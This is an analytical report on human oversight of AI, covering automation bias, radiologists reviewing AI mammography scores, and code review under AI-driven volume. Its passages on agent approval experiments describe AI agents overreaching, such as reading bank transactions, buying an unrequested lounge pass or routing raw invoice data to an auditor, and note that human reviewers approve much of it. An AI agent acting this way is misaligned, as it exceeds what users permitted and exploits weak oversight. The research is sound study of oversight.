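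When an AI offers a conclusion, people often adopt it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Expertise reduced the problem but did not remove it. (People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule correct advice.)

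Deference is one reason a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination beat people working alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Combining helped when the people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate.

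The AI systems in those experiments are now old. If the pattern still holds, there is less reason to combine human and AI judgments wherever AI has since become better than people. Shi and colleagues' attempts to combine people's and models' answers also suggest this.

In those comparisons a person could usually overrule the AI, whereas adding a second approval can only stop more proposals. An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows the difference. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

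One group was asked to approve or block every action, and it blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach, while the other eight ran automatically. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so there was no sign that people checked flagged actions more carefully. Some approvals of overreach were probably deliberate. Most people in both groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32% of the overreach and the second approved 40%.

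The second group used parallel approval, meaning an action ran if either the model or the person approved it. A rule that blocked everything the model flagged would have stopped every overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the eleven necessary actions. The table compares that rule with what people did.

| What happens to flagged actions | Overreach allowed | Necessary actions lost | Errors per day |
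|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks them | 0% | 27% | 3.0 |
| A person decides | 46% | 3% | 3.6 |

If both kinds of error count equally, asking a person slightly increases the total. The break-even κ is about 0.52, so at equal weights asking a person reduces the total only if less than about a third of the agent's actions are overreach. Most real agents probably overreach less often than that, in which case asking a person would help, provided people don't become more lenient as overreach gets rarer.

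### When each checker relies on the other

People can also weaken each other's checks when no AI is involved. Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 got an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had calculated. Errors were not significantly less common when nurses completed a required double check than when they skipped it or left it incomplete.

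When nurses chose to do a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for, but the study was observational, so other differences between those doses and the rest could also explain the result.

Second checks can work when the second person actually checks the work. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) reports a small simulation in which nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time and pairs noticed it every time. Nurses working alone noticed a wrong dose, which took a calculation to spot, 9% of the time, and pairs noticed it 33% of the time.

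Neither study measured how much effort each nurse saved by counting on the other, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. Two independent checkers who each catch 80% of errors let through 4%. If each becomes less careful because someone else will look, and catches only 55%, they let through about 20%, the same as one careful checker working alone. An organization could then remove either checker without raising its error rate, provided the remaining one becomes careful again. The experiment by Piezunka and Schilke found the same kind of adjustment when a voting rule changed.

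People may even rely on a check they wrote themselves. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that had no rules. Perhaps having rules made people feel protected. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these participants saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups.

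### Copying or shared error?

When two reviewers approve the same bad proposals, they may have made the same mistakes independently, or the second may have copied the first. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, shows that the records can be identical in both cases, even when the organization later learns which proposals were bad.

Wang's example has one AI agent that makes a proposal and another that reviews it. Each is right 90% of the time when it judges alone. In the first version, the two share a single source of error on 80% of tasks and err independently on the rest. In the second version, their errors are always independent, but the reviewer copies the first agent's judgment 80% of the time. Wang's formulas give these results for 1,000 proposals:

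| | Shared error | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the first judgment: both wrong | 82 | 82 |
| Reviewer sees the first judgment: they disagree | 36 | 36 |
| Blind review: both wrong | 82 | 10 |
| Blind review: they disagree | 36 | 180 |

If the reviewer can see the first judgment, the votes and outcomes are the same whether the reviewer shares the first judge's error or copies the judgment. Blind review distinguishes the two. If the reviewer was copying, hiding the first judgment also fixes the problem: disagreements rise fivefold and the reviewer stops most of the bad proposals. If the error is shared, blind review changes nothing, and a different reviewer is needed.

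An organization can measure copying by reviewing a random sample of proposals blind. The copying rate is one minus the ratio of the disagreement rate in ordinary review to the disagreement rate in blind review. In the example, that is 1 − 36/180, or 0.8.

Copying also makes agreement misleading in larger groups. In another of Wang's examples, one agent proposes, three review and the majority decides. When the reviewers go from never copying to copying 80% of the time, the share of unanimous votes rises from 69% to 91%, while the error rate rises from 3.5% to 9.6%. A rule that sends only disagreements to a person would send fewer cases even though the group was making more mistakes.

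Blind review has drawbacks, and it brings no benefit where nobody copies. Wang also found that the drawbacks of continuous measurement outweighed its gains in five of six simulated settings, which favours testing occasionally. The simulations used AI agents with a fixed copying rate. People may copy more when they are tired or the case is hard, and only a test can show how much more they do so in a given job.

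In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, the testers judged the dangerous commands without seeing the automated check's verdict, so copying that verdict can't explain why they caught so few of the commands the check missed.

### Can better design repair human review?

Perhaps people fail as approvers because the approval prompts are badly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts a session. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to remove the review layer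 themselves.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only the last step hides the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged requests on one of four screens, and half of the requests were unsafe.

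| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The accuracy measure d rises from about 1.26 on the first screen to 1.77 on the last, so people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just stricter. The break-even κ is 0.059 / 0.308, or about 0.19, ignoring the extra time. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last step only rearranged that information and may have had no effect, since the estimated 7.9-point reduction has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

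These results are a serious objection to treating 13.6% as the best people can do, but they don't show that a better screen would fix the review of a long stream of commands. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, too few for much habituation, and unsafe requests were as common as safe ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Spending twice as long reading each prompt would also add up for someone who faces hundreds.

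Software design can also reduce deference to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an organization that chose its review software by user satisfaction might pick a less effective one.

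People using the best of the four screens still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The software that traced the history for that screen could also block actions itself. In separate tests with two small AI models, it cut the number of unsafe actions that went through from 52 out of 120 to 6 with one model, and from 58 out of 120 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues suggest letting the software decide the clear cases and sending people those where evidence is missing, with a note of what is missing. People would then get fewer prompts, and each would need their judgment.

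In a report on company AI projects, Amazon's cloud business advises starting agents under human approval and giving them more freedom as they prove reliable, "like probation for a new hire" (described in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). This approach depends on reviewers noticing the agent's mistakes. If they approve those mistakes out of habit, the agent's record will look clean and it will be given more freedom anyway.

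## What happened when AI replaced a second human reader in cancer screening?

When breast cancer screening misses a cancer, the mistake usually comes to light, because the cancer tends to grow until it causes symptoms and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore remove a human reader from a screening programme, follow the women and count the missed cancers. Few other fields offer such good evidence on removing a human check.

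### Double reading and arbitration

In most organized European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If neither flags the scan, the woman gets the all-clear. This is series approval, where missed cancers are the false acceptances and needless recalls are the false rejections. Doctors measure these errors by sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds (1 − p_B), and specificity, the share of healthy women it clears (p_G).

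If the two readers disagree, a further reader or a panel usually decides whether to recall the woman. This step is called arbitration or a consensus meeting. Some centres also arbitrate scans that both readers flagged. Like the appeals described earlier, arbitration gives a flagged scan another chance to pass. It prevents needless recalls, but the reader or panel can also clear a woman who has cancer.

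Double reading still misses many cancers. In Britain, about a quarter of breast cancers in the screened population are found through symptoms between screening rounds, according to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool to detect breast cancer* (2023). Double reading also takes a lot of specialists' time, and the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, as Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

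### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans in the top category, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A person still read every scan, but about 92% of the women in this group had one human reader instead of two.

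The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scans with a score of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were instructed to turn the marks on only after reading the scan themselves.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

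| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. AI-supported reading and double reading led to about the same number of errors, 854 and 858, if each interval cancer and each needless recall counts as one error.

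The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here a 20% increase in interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time if the two procedures were equally good.

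The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the true figure were 18% more, there would be one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women, and the programme would save about 2,900 readings for each extra cancer. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires weighing the extra cancers against the saved readings, which a non-inferiority test doesn't do.

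Some interval cancers grow quickly and weren't visible at the time of the scan, so the reader didn't make a mistake. These cancers appear in both groups however well the scans are read, which makes it harder to detect a real difference in how many cancers the readers miss.

The radiologists often overrode the software. They were told to recall women whose scans scored in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. People miss more when there is little to find, as the experiments with rare targets showed. Hernström and colleagues hoped that seeing the scores would lead radiologists to look harder at high-scoring scans, where cancer is more common, and raise fewer false alarms on the others.

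### Finding more cancers and missing fewer

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the researchers counted 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. The control group probably also had cancers that nobody had found yet. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might never have caused symptoms. Doctors call finding and treating such cancers overdiagnosis.

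How much sensitivity improved depends on which explanation is right. If double reading had missed 65 similar cancers in the control group, its true sensitivity was about 62%, and AI-supported reading was 18 points better. If all 65 were harmless and should not count, AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of about 77%, only 3 points better than double reading. In that case the trial also counted 65 false rejections as successes, because a woman with a harmless tumour would have been better off with the all-clear.

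The types of cancer suggest that many of the 76 extra cases were important to find. Of these, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and there was no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers that are least likely to become dangerous. The next round of screening would be a better test, because if AI found dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced ones should turn up in the AI group.

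### AI as the second reader in England

MASAI used AI to decide which scans needed a second person. Two studies in England's National Health Service (NHS) instead tested AI as the second reader for every scan it could process. Google makes the software and employs some of each study's authors.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the AI on old scans from 115,973 women at five screening services. The AI flagged 54.1% of cancers and cleared 94.3% of healthy women, while the first human reader flagged 43.7% and cleared 95.2%. The sensitivities are lower than MASAI's because this study also counted cancers that doctors found at the next screening, three years later. In a simulation that replaced the second reader with the AI, the new pair flagged 231 cancers that the two humans had missed and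 missed 40 that the humans had flagged.

Part of this advantage may come from the AI judging every scan without seeing the first reader's decision. At four of the five services, the second human reader could see that decision and may sometimes have copied it.

The simulation stopped before arbitration, so it counted a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. Warren and colleagues tested the arbitration step using scans from 50,000 women at two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. Twenty-two NHS readers worked in pairs to make 8,732 arbitration decisions, 3,449 on cases read by two people and 5,283 on cases read by a person and the AI. All the scans were several years old, so the decisions did not affect anyone's care.

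| | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pair with the AI was almost 10 points better at finding cancers. Afterwards it was about 1 point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 arbitrated cases where it had flagged a healthy woman. But they also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. For 80 of these women, the original screening had missed the cancer, which was found between rounds or at the next screening.

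The arbitrators prevented about 25 needless recalls for each correct flag they dismissed. On these figures, overruling the AI did more good than harm unless missing a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would say that it is. However, the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so follow-up tests aimed at that spot might not have found the tumour.

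In another 24 women, the AI marked only the cancer, but the arbitrators still cleared them. The arbitrators could compare the scan with earlier ones, which the AI did not use, and may have been reassured when they saw no change. The software also drew only boxes around suspicious areas and did not show how confident it was. Cancers were rare even among arbitrated cases, at fewer than 7%.

Warren and colleagues conclude that the AI pair was non-inferior for both kinds of error, with a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is loose for healthy women. If the share of healthy women cleared had fallen by 5 points, from 96.5% to 91.5%, needless recalls would have more than doubled, from 3.5% to 8.5%. The actual result was far from that limit, and the researchers say a future study could use a smaller margin for specificity.

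Replacing the second reader also moved some of the work to the arbitrators. Ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every flagged scan. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, rather than by half.

### A live run with the wrong threshold

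Kelly and colleagues also connected the AI to live screening at 12 London sites for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. It processed 9,266 cases, but its results did not affect any woman's care, so the run tested the technology rather than the effect of removing a reader.

The AI at first flagged far too many scans: 11.3% at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from 2016. Since then, the services had changed some of their machines, and the human readers had become stricter about whom they recalled. After a review at about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

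Throughout the run, the AI was as good at telling cancers from healthy scans (d) as it had been in the earlier tests, but its threshold no longer suited the scans. An organization can therefore replace a reviewer with an AI that tested well and still get poor error rates because its cases have changed.

This mistake was fairly easy to notice because recall rates are available within days. If the threshold had been wrong in the other direction, the AI would have flagged too few scans, and the missed cancers might have taken years to appear. The whole run included only 73 cancers, too few to reveal a moderate rise in misses.

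A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. It will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

### Scans that no person reads

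Once software can identify very low-risk scans, a screening programme could stop having people read them. Germany's PRAIM study gives some idea of what would happen, although it kept both human readers. The study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

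The AI labelled more than half of the scans "normal". It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Each alert came after the radiologist's own decision, so it could not influence the first look at the scan.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These results depend on a statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI and some used it mainly for scans it had already labelled normal. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls. More than half of the adjusted increase in detection came from in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern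 in this study than in MASAI.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 154,891 scans labelled normal in the AI group. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Leaving the scans unread would have missed those 20 cancers and prevented 1,885 needless recalls, or about 94 for each cancer missed. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the safety net and other AI support found many more cancers than the 20 that would have been missed.

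The 20 cancers may understate how many would be missed if nobody read the scans that the AI classed as normal. Where neither reader used the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans, or about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but readers who saw the "normal" label may have looked less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a label. Based on the figures from readers without the software, leaving the scans unread would avoid only about 45 needless recalls for each cancer missed.

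A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, which Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, tested the removal of human readers more directly. Software cleared the low-risk scans on its own, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, about a third of the total. All 31,301 women's scans also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two procedures without leaving any scan unread by a person.

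According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the partly automated procedure reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. A scan that software clears never leads to a recall, so both the extra recalls and the extra cancers must have come from the scans that people read with AI support. Detection rates leave out cancers that both procedures missed, so this trial doesn't yet provide as much evidence about false acceptances as MASAI does.

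### Removing a reader and adding AI at the same time

MASAI made the same two changes together. Most scans had one human reader instead of two, and the remaining readers saw AI risk scores and marks. The trial had no group with a single unaided reader and none with two AI-supported readers, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Removing the second reader might have increased misses on its own, while the AI support more than offset the increase.

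In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was 4% higher than with double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that AI alone was also non-inferior, finding 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, although people still decided whom to recall. Detection was 17.6% higher in PRAIM, where both readers stayed, and 29% higher in MASAI. This suggests that most of the gain came from helping radiologists, not from removing one. But the comparison is rough because the studies used different software in different populations. *Ten Years* advises against averaging the MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD results because the two trials were designed to answer different questions.

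The AI in MASAI had also been tested for years before it replaced a reader. For example, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested such a system on the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers. An organization takes a greater risk if it replaces a reviewer with a model it has not tested on its own cases. MASAI used one brand of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. They had learned to read scans without AI, so the results may not hold for readers who lose that skill or never acquire it.

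Screening also has better records than most kinds of review. Pathologists examine the tissue from suspicious findings, and registries record cancers in women whom the programme cleared. A company that approves code or pays claims may never learn about many of the bad submissions it accepted, so it could remove a human reviewer without being able to tell whether errors had risen. People who submit code or claims can also learn what a model accepts and change their submissions to match, which does not happen with tumours.

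## What happens when AI produces more proposals than people can review?

Staff at a breast screening programme know roughly how many scans they will have to read next year, but a software company whose programmers start using AI agents may suddenly have twice as many changes to review with the same staff. Reviewing one change twice then uses time that someone could have spent reviewing another change for the first time.

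### The same readings spread over more proposals

Suppose staff can do 200 readings a week, half of all proposals are bad, and each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. The staff can read 100 proposals twice and accept only those that both reviewers approve, or read 200 proposals once.

| | 100 proposals read twice | 200 proposals read once |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 32 | 80 |
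| Bad proposals accepted | 3 | 25 |
| Wrong decisions per 100 proposals | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| Bad share of accepted work | 9% | 24% |

Errors per proposal barely change, but the organization accepts eight times as many bad proposals and two and a half times as many good ones. The product manager would probably call this a success, but the engineer on call for failures would disagree.

Whether the second reading is worth keeping depends on how many proposals arrive. If only 100 arrive, the staff have time to read them all twice, and the break-even κ for dropping the second reading is 0.85, as before. If 200 arrive and the staff still read each one twice, they never get to half of them. Of the 100 good proposals, the reviewers reject 18 and leave 50 unread, so 68% fail, compared with 20% under single reading. The break-even κ is then

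(0.68 − 0.20) / (0.25 − 0.031) ≈ 2.2.

Because half the proposals are bad, κ here is simply the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection. An organization whose false acceptances cost twice as much as its false rejections should therefore read everything twice when 100 proposals arrive, and once when 200 do. Its reviewers and its costs are the same in both cases. (If the second reviewer reads only what the first one passed, 200 readings cover 131 proposals instead of 100, and the break-even κ at the higher volume is about 1.8.)

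Above 200 proposals a week, the staff can't read every proposal even once. Further growth reduces the share they read under both procedures equally, so the break-even κ stays at 2.2. Letting the unread proposals through does less harm than stopping them if κ is below 1, as in an organization with no reviewers.

### Less time, longer queues and a different mix

This calculation assumes that people read as carefully as before. If they halve the time they spend on each proposal, and a reviewer's impression works like an average of many small observations, the accuracy measure d falls by a factor of √2, from 1.52 to 1.07. A reviewer who was right 78% of the time would then be right about 70% of the time. Real reviewers' accuracy may fall less if they skip the easy parts, or more if they stop running the code.

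The number of proposals can also understate the work of reviewing them. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), summarizing a paper about Meta, reports that over a year the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code per change by 106%. Together, these imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that Meta's reviewers got to within 24 hours was falling, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

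Review delays rise sharply as reviewers near full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to decision is the reading time divided by (1 − load), where load is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80% load, a proposal takes five times as long as the reading itself. A 19% increase in volume raises the load to 95%, and a proposal then takes twenty times as long as the reading. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. A team that receives 200 proposals a week and can decide 100 will have a backlog of 1,000 after ten weeks, which would take another ten weeks to clear even if no new proposals arrived.

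Some delayed proposals fail because the author gives up or the surrounding code changes. A first-come, first-served queue delays good and bad proposals alike, so it has the same effect as a reviewer whose p_G and p_B are equal. It adds false rejections without improving the quality of what gets through.

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the software executive Avery Pennarun, writing as apenwarr (2026), proposes as a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process about ten times slower. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours if a colleague has to review it, about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design, and about a quarter of a year if another team has to schedule the work. Pennarun counts elapsed time, most of it waiting, and says the rule has no theoretical basis. The queueing formula does give a factor of ten for a reviewer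 who is busy 90% of the time, but that factor applies to the reading time rather than the writing time.

If the rule is even roughly right, writing code faster saves little time. An AI that cuts the bug fix from 30 minutes to 3 saves less than a tenth of the five hours. Pennarun concludes that the only lasting way to go faster is to have fewer reviews, but that organizations can't simply stop reviewing. He worries that people who stop will end up with an AI whose every change adds as many bugs as it fixes.

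AI also changes what people submit, because authors will try weaker ideas when a proposal takes an afternoon instead of a month. If 70% of the extra 100 proposals in the example were bad, an organization using single reading would accept 64 good proposals and 30 bad ones, so 32% of the accepted work would be bad. If the AI wrote better proposals than the staff and only 30% of the extra ones were bad, the figure would be 17%.

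Reviewers may also lose clues they used to rely on. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which worked while good writing took effort. Now that AI can make any paper read well, a reviewer who still relies on the prose will approve more bad papers, so p_B rises even though the reviewer works exactly as before. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. Code reviewers may have a similar problem with tidy formatting and confident descriptions of what a change does.

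### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't show exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Its estimates of AI's effect range from a 1.5-fold to a 2.1-fold increase.

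Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review went from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Applying the human-review shares to the growth in volume gives these approximate totals:

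| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly as expected given the larger number of reviewers. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra changes were approved without comment or accepted with no human review. Reviewers may read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but the median reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before while still commenting on only about three changes a month.

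Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Reverts also did not rise as a share of the pull requests submitted by developers who adopted AI. After merging an AI-written change, these developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

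That caution seems right, because reverts are a poor measure of false acceptances. A bad change is reverted only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it, and AI makes repairs easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of merged changes are bad and the team reverts half of them, so 1% of changes get reverted. If the bad share rises to 3% but the team reverts only a third and patches the rest, the revert rate is still 1%. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Without records of reported bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

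The study also counted how many pull requests were themselves reverts, but did not trace which changes people later reverted. It found that AI-labelled pull requests were much less likely to be reverts, which may only mean that people seldom ask an AI to revert changes. The finding doesn't show that AI-written code needed reverting less often.

Even if the proportion of bad changes stayed the same, merging 3.1 times as many changes would mean merging about 3.1 times as many bad ones, which is Naito's point about absolute numbers.

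AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a final decision than the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month. Among changes that people reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took 63 hours or more from first commit to merge before the rise in volume, 114 or more at the peak, and around 73 or more in 2026. Overall delays fell in 2026 mainly because more changes bypassed human review with comments.

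### More code than software

Merging more changes is also not the same as shipping more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools shrank at each step towards a finished product:

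| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks at steps people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If, for illustration, code and human effort had equal weight in a single step, 2.8 times as much code would raise that step's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

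The gap between commits and releases is not enough reason to remove reviewers. It would look the same whether reviewers were delaying good work or stopping bad work, and the study doesn't directly measure software quality. Data from four app marketplaces don't show which was happening either. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

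Other recent evidence on code quality is mixed. He and colleagues cite their own earlier work on open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, which found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality, with code becoming more complex. They also cite Popescu and colleagues (2026), who found that people rewrite or replace agent-written code more often. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), developers had no more trouble building on code that others had written with AI than on code written without it. These studies mostly measure how easy code is to maintain and provide little evidence about how often it fails in use.

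### What Amazon's outages can and can't show

Amazon responded to its outages in March 2026 by adding reviews, but reports differ on what it added, so it is unclear whether the case fills that gap. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

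The 90-day "code safety reset" could explain part of the disagreement. If its two-reviewer rule applied whether or not engineers used AI to write the code, Amazon could have added a layer of human review without making a special rule for AI. According to NDTV, the reset also required engineers to document each change. The claim about senior sign-off is still disputed.

The cause of the incidents is also unclear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon maintains that AI tools played a part in only one incident. A second reviewer might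 well have approved the change behind that incident if they had relied on the same outdated wiki as the tool.

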